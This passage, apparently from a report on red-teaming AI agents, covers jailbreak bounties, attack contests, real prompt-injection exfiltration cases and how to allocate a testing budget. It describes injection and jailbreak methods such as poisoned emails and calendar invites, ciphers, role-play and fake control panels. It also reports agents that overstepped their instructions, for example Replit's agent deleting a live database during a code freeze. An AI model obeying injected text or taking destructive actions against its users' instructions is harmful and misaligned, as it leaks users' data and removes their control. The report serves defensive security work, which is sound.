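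Contest results remain useful after the contest ends. When Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models, in December, it said that it uses the contests to identify new techniques and build benchmarks from them. In the tracker's injection results, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

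### Bounties for a universal jailbreak

Developers also run bounties on particular safeguards. Anthropic started paying for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Its earlier bounty had covered only models that were already public, while the new one tested safeguards still in development.

Anthropic ran a bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. It offered up to \$15,000 for a single jailbreak that could extract detailed answers to ten prohibited questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none succeeded. But this version of the filters refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run.

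Anthropic then made the filters less restrictive and reduced the compute they needed, and in February 2025 it let the public attack the new version for a week. This time participants had to get the model to answer eight questions, all about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. Anthropic paid the four a total of \$55,000.

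The two results conflict less than they appear to. If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search will find none about 44% of the time. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the first bounty is therefore weak evidence that the original filters were stronger, although they may well have been, since they blocked more.

Anthropic points out that the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally respond to people who repeatedly triggered them.

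Anthropic has continued to run bounties since then. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme that ended in May 2025, when participants moved on to testing the filters on the new Claude Opus 4. The company now has a standing programme, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists testing the company's monitoring systems among the goals. This tests a second safeguard with the same attacks, since a universal jailbreak is less dangerous if the monitors catch it.

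OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered \$25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat, and \$10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several different jailbreaks. Participants had to apply or be invited, and everything they tried or found was confidential.

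OpenAI offered nearly the same terms for GPT-5, with the added condition that the jailbreak must not trigger moderation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited the challenge to the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward:

| Target | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
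|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 10 | \$25,000 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | \$25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | \$25,000, later \$50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | \$50,000 |

OpenAI announced the permanent programme without saying how many people took part in the earlier rounds, how many hours they spent or whether anyone won. A larger reward may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or just that OpenAI wants to attract more people.

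Like the biology campaigns on GPT-5, these bounties rewarded only dangerous answers, so nobody earned anything by turning an agent against its user.

### Bounties for agent failures

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays researchers for reporting prompt injections that hijack someone's agent and make it leak data or act harmfully (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, Codex, Operator and connectors among the products the program covers. The maximum reward is \$7,500, less than a third of what OpenAI offered in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent.

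The conditions exclude some serious failures. A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time, so an injection that succeeds in 40% of attempts doesn't qualify, even though an attacker could send it to thousands of people. To earn the top reward, a researcher must also recommend clear fixes. This requirement is reasonable for a faulty permission check, but harder to meet when the weakness is that a model confuses data with instructions.

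Researchers testing connectors that use MCP must also obey the terms of any third party involved. This protects companies that never agreed to take part, but it may discourage tests of the combinations of services that OpenAI is least able to simulate, since a safe test might require accounts with several outside services and permission to attack them.

The programme excludes general jailbreaks. A researcher who finds one can instead apply to one of OpenAI's private bounties, but only if one of them covers the relevant risk at the time.

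### What outside attackers add

Contests provide many attempts for little prize money. Gray Swan (2025) reported \$171,800 in prizes for the spring contest, which comes to about ten cents per attempt. The prize total excludes the cost of running the models and the platform, but few developers could hire 2,000 testers for a month at close to that price.

Contests also bring in a wider variety of people, though a small group makes most of the attempts. Gray Swan says its community has more than 23,000 red-teamers, but only 464 took part in the indirect-injection contest. The 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts, averaging about 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80.

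The main benefit of a large crowd may be that it is more likely to include someone who thinks of something new. In the indirect-injection contest, one participant wrote 63 closely related attacks, telling the agent it was inside a simulation and giving it a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The method was one of the most widely applicable in the contest, and it might not have been found without that participant.

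But a crowd won't necessarily cover every technique. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, with about four strategies per attempt. Participants argued that the harmful action was justified in about half of the attempts, but used a second language in only 0.6%, or about three attempts for each model and scenario. Only 1.9% of the multilingual attempts succeeded, but so few attempts are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with another language.

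Outside testers also have more time than a team working towards a launch date. Anthropic's public test would have looked like a complete success if it had ended after five days. A permanent bounty gives researchers even more time and lets them retest a product after the developer changes it.

A bounty can cover the released product with all its safeguards, as OpenAI's does for the Atlas browser. Both Gray Swan contests used simulated services, and the later one also left out external filters, so the contests mostly measured the models' own resistance.

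### Limits of contests and bounties

Organisers and sponsors decide what counts as a success, and participants have little reason to look for anything else. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first classifier bounty focused on a single universal jailbreak. Willison argued that a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the bounty's ten questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

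The focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense for biological weapons, where a single answer would be of little use to an attacker, but it would work poorly for prompt injection, where one success may be enough to steal a password. A developer that reports "no universal jailbreak found" should also report what any partial jailbreaks achieved.

Prizes can steer people towards easy targets. In the spring contest, Gray Swan promised fast-tracked job interviews to the ten participants with the most successful attacks. Someone aiming for a high total would do better to reuse a proven method on a weak model than to spend a week on the strongest one. In the later contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000, even though Gray Swan had hidden the models' names.

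Low pay may have the same effect. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, one participant earned \$10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year, or less than \$10 each.

Organisers can design prizes to reduce this problem. The spring contest also rewarded speed and early successes. In a separate \$10,000 prize for finding harmless requests that agents wrongly refused, each participant's entries had to differ meaningfully from one another. Contests could apply the same rule to successful attacks. OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT agent had a different weakness. It guaranteed the \$25,000 only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, and someone who found a second could receive at most a discretionary award.

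Secrecy makes the results harder to use elsewhere. OpenAI's bounty participants can't publish even their failed prompts, so other developers can't check whether the same attacks work on their products. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but gave the full set only to UK AISI and CAISI. The developer of a weaker closed model therefore wouldn't receive the 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although they succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model. Gray Swan did publish 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had worked on no closed model. Wider publication would help attackers, but developers could exchange successful attacks privately.

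Bounties also leave a poor record of failed attacks, as the specialists' submissions on ChatGPT agent did. Even in Anthropic's public test, the count of 339 participants may exclude people who failed the first question, because it matches the number who passed it. Contests record failures better because Gray Swan logs every attempt. It can then count the rarely used strategies and design the next contest around them.

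The most serious limit of a bounty on a released product is that testing starts after customers already have it. OpenAI opened applications for the ChatGPT agent bounty on 17 July 2025, the day the product launched, and testing began 12 days later, on 29 July. By contrast, the spring contest included several unreleased models, and Anthropic has paid people to attack safeguards before using them publicly.

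## Failures found after launch

When somebody finds a failure in a released agent, the developer either missed it in testing or found it and put off fixing it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 with some known connector risks unresolved. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a failure was missed or left for later.

Security researchers demonstrated five of the eight failures in this table. The other three, which involved Replit, Claude Code and OpenClaw, harmed someone. Developers don't publish full lists of the configurations they test, so the last column is inferred from how each failure happened.

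| Product | What happened | When it came to light | What testing probably missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email could make the assistant leak internal files | January 2025, after thousands of businesses had adopted it | Technique |
| ChatGPT deep research | An email could make the agent leak data from an inbox | June 2025, four months after launch | Tool combination |
| Replit's coding agent | The agent deleted a customer's live database | July 2025, during the customer's project | Environment, permissions |
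| Claude Code | Spies used the agent to break into organisations | September 2025, during the attacks | Technique, episode length |
| Gemini with Google Calendar | An invitation could make the assistant reveal private meetings | Disclosed in January 2026 | Permissions |
| OpenClaw | The agent lost an instruction and deleted over 200 emails | During a user's ordinary work | Episode length |
| Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension could set off the agent | Disclosed in July 2026 | Environment |
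| ChatGPT's code containers | One account could plant instructions for another and collect its data | 2026, in the released product | Environment |

### Leaks through email and calendars

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the Copilot attack, which began with an email that looked like ordinary business. When an employee asked a work question, Copilot could retrieve this email along with internal files. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential data into its answer in a form that sent the data outside the company as soon as the answer appeared on screen.

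Microsoft had a filter for injections, another for outside links, and a list of approved sites the page could load content from. Researchers at Aim Security got past all three. Each safeguard would have stopped a cruder attack, so testing them separately with obvious attacks could have made the product look well protected. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

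Wider testing might have caught this flaw, because the technique was partly familiar. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email also made the assistant collect data from the inbox. That attack worked only if the victim clicked a link. A red team could have started from it and looked for a version that needed no click. Reddy and Gujral think strictly separating outside emails from internal content could also have blocked the later attack, although Copilot would then ignore some useful information.

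The deep research leak depended on a combination of tools. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that the agent could read the user's Gmail and open web pages, so an email containing injected instructions could make it find personal data in the inbox and send it to an attacker's site. A test plan that paired every connector with browsing would have included this combination, if OpenAI already offered the Gmail connector when it tested the agent.

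Testing Gmail with browsing once might not have been enough. The agent blocked Radware's first attempts, and later ones worked only some of the time, but the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. A red team that stopped after the early attempts would have recorded the combination as resistant to attack.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so the agent could not attach stolen data to them. In September, a Radware researcher reported a way to leak data without altering any address, and OpenAI took until mid-December to fix that. The August fix was too narrow because it blocked only one way of sending data out. Requiring the agent to get permission before opening any address supplied by an email would have made both attacks harder,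 but it would have interrupted users more often when they wanted the agent to follow links in their mail.

The second attack could also outlast a single conversation, because an attacker could get instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent with memory turned off, and that simple rule would have prevented this part of the attack.

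In the Gemini case, the attacker hid an instruction in a calendar invitation, where it did nothing until the user asked about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new event and gave the user a harmless answer, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event. Read-only access, which OpenAI chose for ChatGPT agent's connectors at launch, would have stopped this attack but not the deep research leak, in which the agent only had to read the mail and open a web page.

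### Weaknesses outside the model

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had a flaw that testing with more prompt injections would probably not have exposed. The extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click came from a person. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that any other installed extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode.

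A test with a hostile extension would have found this, and an ordinary code review might have too. Checking where a command comes from before acting on it is a familiar design rule in software security.

A tester with only one account would not have seen the flaw in ChatGPT's code containers. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, and those belonging to different accounts can't communicate directly. But Check Point Research found that they could all reach the same internal service for installing software, and that one account's container could read data another had left there. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration in which the victim's agent picked up instructions from this service, fetched the victim's email and left it where the attacker could collect it. The attacker first had to get the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation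 that sent the agent to the service.

OpenAI has since retired the service. A rule barring containers from different accounts from writing to a shared service would have prevented the leak, even if nobody had predicted the attack.

### Failures without an attacker

Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software. The customer had announced the freeze and repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission. Nobody had attacked the agent. According to the public account, the deletion happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

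*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by rebuilding the Replit incident offline with invented data. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's tests to check the fix wipes a table in the live database. A control version differed only in using a temporary database for the tests. Five current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, but the records survived in all 15 control sessions. This supports the explanation, although a rebuilt environment can't show exactly what happened inside Replit's product.

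The test is easy to run once somebody has thought of it, but a red team that looks only for attackers has no reason to put a shared database in its environment. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in the InjecAgent benchmark, where all 1,054 cases involve an attacker.

Giving the agent separate credentials that couldn't change live data would have protected Replit's customer even if the agent had ignored every instruction. In the OpenClaw failure, the user had told the agent only to suggest emails for deletion, but the inbox was so long that the agent condensed its earlier history to make room and lost the instruction. A test with a short inbox would not have triggered this. A similar safeguard outside the conversation, such as requiring the user to confirm each deletion, would have stayed in place when the agent condensed its history.

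Wang and colleagues built 108 such reconstructions of 96 incidents, some with attackers and some without. The five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Every model failed more often in the incidents without an attacker than in those involving prompt injection. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 26% and zero. A real attacker could revise an injection until it worked, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

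Requiring confirmation prevented all harm in the reconstructions that used it. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, while a real user may approve a dangerous action out of habit. A warning after each tool result also helped when it named the danger and its consequence, and it reduced the harm rate to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The five models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions when given a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger. Developers can write a warning that names the danger only if they already know about it.

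### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

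The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. The work continued across sessions over several days. A red team that judged each request or session separately could therefore have missed the pattern. Anthropic does not say whether its pre-launch tests included campaigns of this length.

This failure is harder to prevent with a simple rule than the others. Banning security work would also block professionals who use the same methods to protect their clients. Anthropic could ask customers to prove that they have permission to test a system, but attackers might forge the proof. In this case, the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts. Long, multi-session tests would help measure how much damage an attacker can do before being detected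 and banned.

### Four failures NVIDIA found repeatedly

Individual incidents can be flukes, so it helps to know which failures keep recurring. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a red team that tested several agents over six months, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four recurring failures, though not how many agents had each one:

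| Failure | Why it mattered | NVIDIA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missing access control | Colleagues could use an agent that held somebody else's credentials | Admit only authorised users, and give the agent no more permissions than its user has |
| Arbitrary code execution | Anyone who influenced the model might run their own commands | Avoid command-line tools, or isolate them |
| Open network access | The agent could send data anywhere | Block outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses |
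| Exposed secrets | The agent could read passwords and access keys stored as plain text | Keep lasting secrets out of the agent's reach and issue short-lived ones when needed |

A tester with a second account could find missing access control in minutes, but a developer who followed NVIDIA's rule from the start wouldn't need the test to find it. Scanning the agent's files and settings would find many exposed secrets without trying to manipulate the model.

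Testing is much less adequate for code execution, because many ordinary commands can run an attacker's code. NVIDIA found that a second model reviewing commands tended to approve those for installing packages or running tests, since developers use them all the time. Even if a red team found 50 ways to run such code and the developer blocked them all, an attacker could look for another. Isolating the code execution tool limits the damage from the ways nobody has found. A coding agent needs to run code, so isolating the tool will usually be more practical than removing it.

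Restricting network access made NVIDIA's own attacks slower and less reliable. But the restriction is hard to apply to a product such as deep research, which is meant to browse the open web. It also fails if an approved address can pass data to an attacker. The Copilot attack, for example, sent data out through one of Microsoft's own services. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes another attack in which Claude could reach only Anthropic's servers, but an attacker could use them to upload a victim's data to the attacker's account. A red team should therefore test what each approved address can do, which is a much smaller job than testing the whole internet.

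The rules also need to be applied together. Even where NVIDIA's testers couldn't send data over the network, they persuaded agents to reveal credentials in the chat. Keeping the credentials away from the agents would have prevented this.

NVIDIA most often saw developers rely on written instructions telling the model to avoid risky behaviour. Its testers could frequently get around these by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. A red team whose findings appear on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms and other advisers, found an extreme version of this weakness in a consumer assistant, which had permission to edit the file containing its safety instructions. The testers removed the instructions and took over the assistant's private container, using only the chat window available to any customer.

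### When the tested setup differs from the product

A product can be weaker than the setup in which a red team tested its model, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried to recreate reported failures. In 51 of their 108 reconstructions, none of the five current models caused harm at first. Older or weaker models then reproduced the failure in 23 of those 51, which suggests that newer models have stopped making some of the old mistakes. In another three, the agent caused harm once it had more steps.

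Eleven more lacked a detail of the real product that the public report had left out, and eight of these produced harm after the researchers restored it. For example, several products automatically display images in an agent's reply, which can send data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. A tester using the same model through a plain text interface could not see that leak.

A test environment can also have fewer safeguards than the launched product. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test environment without guardrails that it uses in production. It concluded that those guardrails would have flagged its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face as unsafe.

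Developers who switch safeguards off for some tests can also run the most important attacks on the version they ship, with both the default settings and the riskiest settings a customer can choose. For Claude for Chrome, that would have included testing with the "Act without asking" setting.

### Why reported failures are a biased sample

Which failures become public depends on who looks for them and who notices them. Wang and colleagues studied 199 agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Researchers demonstrated 89 of them on shipped products, and 76 of those demonstrations used prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection.

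The incidents with known harm probably underrepresent thefts, because a company notices when its database disappears but may never notice an attack that quietly copies its email. They therefore don't show that injections pose little risk to customers.

The balance between attacks and other failures in a catalogue also depends on what its compilers include. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which an agent's owner was malicious, which would rule out the espionage campaign. Kumar and colleagues use broader criteria and go back to 2022. Their records include 81 cases in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm. Of these, 44 were attacks in the wild and 34 were failures without an attacker. The proportions in either catalogue are not a reliable guide for developers to how likely each kind of failure is.

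Some products receive much more scrutiny than others. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main sample. A product with few reported failures may be safe, or it may have few users and no researchers studying it.

Individual reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records they initially collected. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

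The largest gap in the public record is the failures that testing prevented. Kumar and colleagues note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". Developers mention some of the attacks they fixed before launch, such as UK AISI's seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, but nobody publishes a full record. It is therefore impossible to tell from the eight failures in the table what share of failures testing caught.

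## How to spend a limited red-teaming budget

A developer that can't test every configuration has to decide which ones to test and for how long. A sensible rule is to estimate how much harm a flaw in each configuration would cause, then spend each hour of testing where it reduces expected harm the most.

### Weighting configurations by risk

Each configuration's weight is the product of three estimates: severity, exposure and likelihood of attack. The invented small-business agent had expected harm of \$80 per 1,000 episodes from paying invoices and \$8 from handling email. These assumed figures would produce those totals:

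| | Invoices | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: loss from one successful attack | \$1,600 | \$100 |
| Exposure: episodes out of every 1,000 | 50 | 800 |
| Likelihood: share of episodes attacked successfully | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected harm | \$80 | \$8 |

Invoices therefore have ten times the weight of email, even though customers use the agent for email 16 times as often.

Suppose the red team has 100 hours for these two jobs and treats each as a single configuration with one flaw. The chance that a flaw survives $n$ hours of testing is $e^{-0.05n}$, which halves about every 14 hours. If the developer fixes every flaw the team finds, and the team spends $n$ hours on invoices, the expected harm left is

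$$10e^{-0.05n}+e^{-0.05(100-n)}.$$

At the start, an hour on invoices removes ten times as much expected harm as an hour on email. The team should therefore test only invoices until the expected harm there has fallen from 10 to 1, which takes $\ln(10)/0.05\approx 46$ hours. From then on, an hour removes the same expected harm in either place, so the team should divide the other 54 hours evenly. The total is about 73 hours for invoices and 27 for email.

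| Hours on invoices | Hours on email | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 91 | 9 | 0.74 |
| 73 | 27 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.90 |

Spending no hours on email is worse than splitting the hours evenly. Dividing the hours in proportion to the weights, at 91 and 9, also gives email too little time.

### The theory of optimal search

This calculation comes from the search for submarines. Search theory began during the Second World War with Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's anti-submarine research group (Richardson, *Search Theory*, 1986). Koopman (1957) published results that closely matched a chapter of a confidential naval report.

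*A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes Koopman's simplest case, in which a target is in one of two regions and the searcher can travel only a limited distance. The same mathematics applies to the two configurations, including a threshold below which one region gets no effort. So with a budget of 46 hours or less, the red team should not test email.

Koopman also noticed that a searcher who plans for a small budget, finds nothing and then gets more time can reach the same optimal split of effort as one who knew the full budget from the start. A red team can therefore decide how to spend each hour as it comes, which is useful when the launch date might move.

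Iida (1984) studied a version in which each location has its own reward and searching costs money, so severity weights are not new to search theory either. Including the cost of searching also helps a team decide when to stop. In the example, after 100 well-divided hours, one more hour would remove about ten cents of expected harm per 1,000 episodes. If customers will run a million episodes before the next release, that hour is worth about \$100.

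The exponential curve is the weakest part of the example because it assumes that testers are equally productive from the first hour. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) gives a method for other curves, since the exponential one had "definite drawbacks" outside many military uses. If each configuration needed 20 hours of preparation before testers could find anything, the best split that includes email would leave expected harm of 1.41, compared with 1.18 if all 100 hours went to invoices. When preparation takes many hours, a team may do better to skip a low-risk configuration than to test it briefly.

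The example also assumes that the two flaws are unrelated. If the same injection works in both places, as CAISI's attacks did across four simulated settings, the team can test for it wherever that is cheapest.

### Attackers who respond to the allocation

If a successful attack would do the same damage in either configuration, and the weights of 10 and 1 reflect only how often the developer expects attackers to try each, the formula still assigns 73 hours to the first and 27 to the second. But the flaw in the less-tested configuration will then remain with probability 0.26, compared with 0.08 under an even split. An attacker could find it by trying both configurations, without seeing the test plan.

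Nakai (1988) distinguishes searches for an object that can't respond from searches for someone who chooses where to hide. The second kind usually requires game theory. A software flaw can't move, but an attacker can choose a different flaw to exploit. If severity is equal, splitting the testing budget evenly between the two configurations minimizes the chance of success for an attacker who picks the weaker one.

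Weights based on severity don't have this problem. If the flaw in invoices would cause ten times the damage, the probability that it remains after the 73 hours is 0.026. An attacker trying to maximize damage can then expect 10 × 0.026 = 0.26 from invoices and 1 × 0.26 from email, and so gains nothing by switching. This assumes that attackers value the same things the developer fears losing, which is roughly true of stolen money but less so of leaked mail.

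A developer can therefore rely on severity more than on exposure or past attack frequency, both of which attackers can change.

### How developers choose what to test

Developers seldom publish numerical weights for their red-teaming priorities, but some explain how they set them. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concentrated on biological scenarios that were plausible, gave AI a central role, would cause harm above a certain threshold and offered lessons for other cases. It then listed the stages an attacker would have to complete and looked for "critical steps". A step was critical if an attacker could not succeed without it, several types of attacker would need it, and AI could do much of the work. OpenAI labelled steps that were common but not always necessary "semi-critical".

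Testing the necessary steps is efficient because a safeguard that reliably blocks one step can stop every attack that depends on that step. The method is less helpful for prompt injection, where an attacker may need only a single payment. OpenAI's criteria also work as filters, so they might exclude an implausible but catastrophic scenario that might be kept if severity were multiplied by likelihood.

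Microsoft's red team also recommends starting with the possible harms and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). By this reasoning, the same model deserves more attention when it summarises patient records than when it helps people write stories.

They also drop attacks that require more capability than the model has. For example, a small model may not be able to decode instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. Among the remaining attacks, they favour simple ones, because real attackers seldom use sophisticated methods when simple ones work.

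Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against spending the whole budget on the model. In one product that processed video, testing the model's refusals would have missed the serious flaw, an outdated component that an attacker could exploit with a specially made video file to reach internal systems.

Published lists can help a team notice risks it has forgotten. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and MITRE, an American research organisation, publish lists of risks that apply to agents. Where possible, Microsoft's team matches its attacks to two MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK for computer attacks in general and ATLAS for attacks on AI. But a general list can't show how much weight each risk should get for a particular product. Teams that work from the same list may also overlook the same risks.

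### Experiments that compare allocation rules

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested several rules on 824 recorded runs of an airline customer-service agent. The runs covered 70 scenarios, such as changing a flight or paying for a booking. Each scenario had an impact score from 1 (only looking something up) to 5 (an irreversible action).

Their best rule uses Thompson sampling, a method for deciding what to try next under uncertainty. For each scenario $i$, the program draws a plausible failure rate $\theta_i$ from

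$$\text{Beta}(1+\text{failures},\;1+\text{passes})$$

and runs the scenario with the highest value of impact times $\theta_i$. For a scenario nobody has tried, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the program will sometimes draw a high one and test it. After ten passes and no failures, the average draw is only 8%, and the program usually spends its trials elsewhere. In the best version, the program also predicts failure rates for untried scenarios from features such as whether they involve a payment.

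Maji and Ghose Chowdhury scored each rule by adding up the impact of every failed run, as a percentage of the highest total possible with the same number of trials:

| Rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to every scenario | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact times failure rate so far | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
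| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, most of the benefit came from multiplying impact by the observed failure rate. Rules that adapted to results also avoided wasting trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed, while about a third of trials went to those scenarios when all scenarios were tested equally.

However, the score counts repeats of the same failure. A rule could do very well with 50 trials by repeating a few severe scenarios that nearly always fail. A red team would gain much less from this, since it can report a flaw after seeing it a few times and move on. Similarly, ASPIRE's search without exploration produced many successful attacks but found few distinct vulnerabilities. The airline experiment also had no attackers and used GPT-4o, an old model. It is good evidence that using impact scores and feedback works better than giving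 every scenario equal attention, but weak evidence for how much a red team would gain.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways to order attacks instead of scenarios. The experiment used 30 known jailbreaks and allowed five attempts at each harmful request. One rule simply started with the jailbreaks that had worked most often in the past. Others added advice from a language model about which jailbreaks suited the request, feedback from earlier requests, or both. These are the shares of requests for which a jailbreak succeeded on GPT-5.2:

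| Information used | No added safeguard | With Llama Guard, a content filter |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | 77.0% | 19.0% |
| Past success and model's advice | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Past success and feedback | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| All three | 79.8% | 34.6% |

Ranking jailbreaks by past success was very useful against the unprotected model, where trying them in random order worked on only 19% of requests. But adding the filter changed which jailbreaks worked best. The top-ranked jailbreak fell out of the top ten, and the seventh became the most effective.

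A developer who kept using the old order would therefore overestimate the filter. It would seem to cut the success rate by 75%, when the best available order showed a cut of 57%. The targets were question-answering models without tools, but an outdated ranking could mislead an agent's red team in the same way.

### Wide search and deep attack

Once a team has its weights, it still has to decide how many times to attack one configuration before trying another. Suppose one of 22 equally risky configurations has a flaw, and each attack on that configuration has a 10% chance of exposing it. Trying each configuration once gives a 10% chance of finding the flaw. Making all 22 attempts on one configuration, chosen at random, gives only a 4% chance, because the team will probably pick the wrong one.

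Persistence is more valuable when testers can tailor attacks to the target, as CAISI and UK AISI did. A practical plan is to start with a short, wide search, then concentrate on configurations that have high weights or where attacks nearly worked.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a contest team that followed a similar plan with a limited number of interactions. The team knew little about the defenders' weaknesses at the start, so it observed how different attack strategies performed before choosing a policy for the tournament. One of its four planning programs rotated through the strategies, giving each a fair trial, but couldn't adapt to what worked.

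### People and automated attackers

People and programs can share this work. In one hour, at an assumed cost of \$150, a tester could run four 15-minute episodes. The same money would buy 40 automated episodes at the earlier estimate of \$3.75 each with GPT-6 Astra. Automation is the better purchase when a program can choose sensible attacks and grade the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it to try more techniques and to repeat attacks often enough to estimate how likely they are to work.

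Setting priorities, designing attacks that combine several parts of a product and recognising new kinds of harm are left to people. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used injections in a less common language to learn about a product's internal functions. They then planted an injection that produced a script to run those functions, and used it to extract private data. An automated attacker that only reworded injections would have been unlikely to find this sequence.

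Grading results in specialist fields also takes human time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models reliable enough to recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. A team that spends its budget on a million automated attacks in one of these fields, with no expert to read the results, may not be able to trust the verdicts.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest having people write a small set of attacks and a program generate many variations of them. This makes better use of expensive human work, although the variations may all rely on the same technique. They also suggest assigning human testers to areas that have no reliable automated test yet. As the automated tests for an area improve, the developer can move its human testers to less familiar areas.

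### Retesting after updates

A team also has to keep some of its budget for the product's next version. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attacking and fixing, partly because a fix can introduce new risks.

The same weights can guide a retest if the team estimates how likely the update is to have made its earlier results worthless. Suppose that, after the 73 and 27 hours of testing, the developer changes the email connector. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that email now has a new flaw as serious as the original, and a 5% chance that the change has affected invoices in the same way. The expected harm is now

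$$10\times(0.95\times0.026+0.05)\approx0.75$$

for invoices and

$$0.5\times0.26+0.5\approx0.63$$

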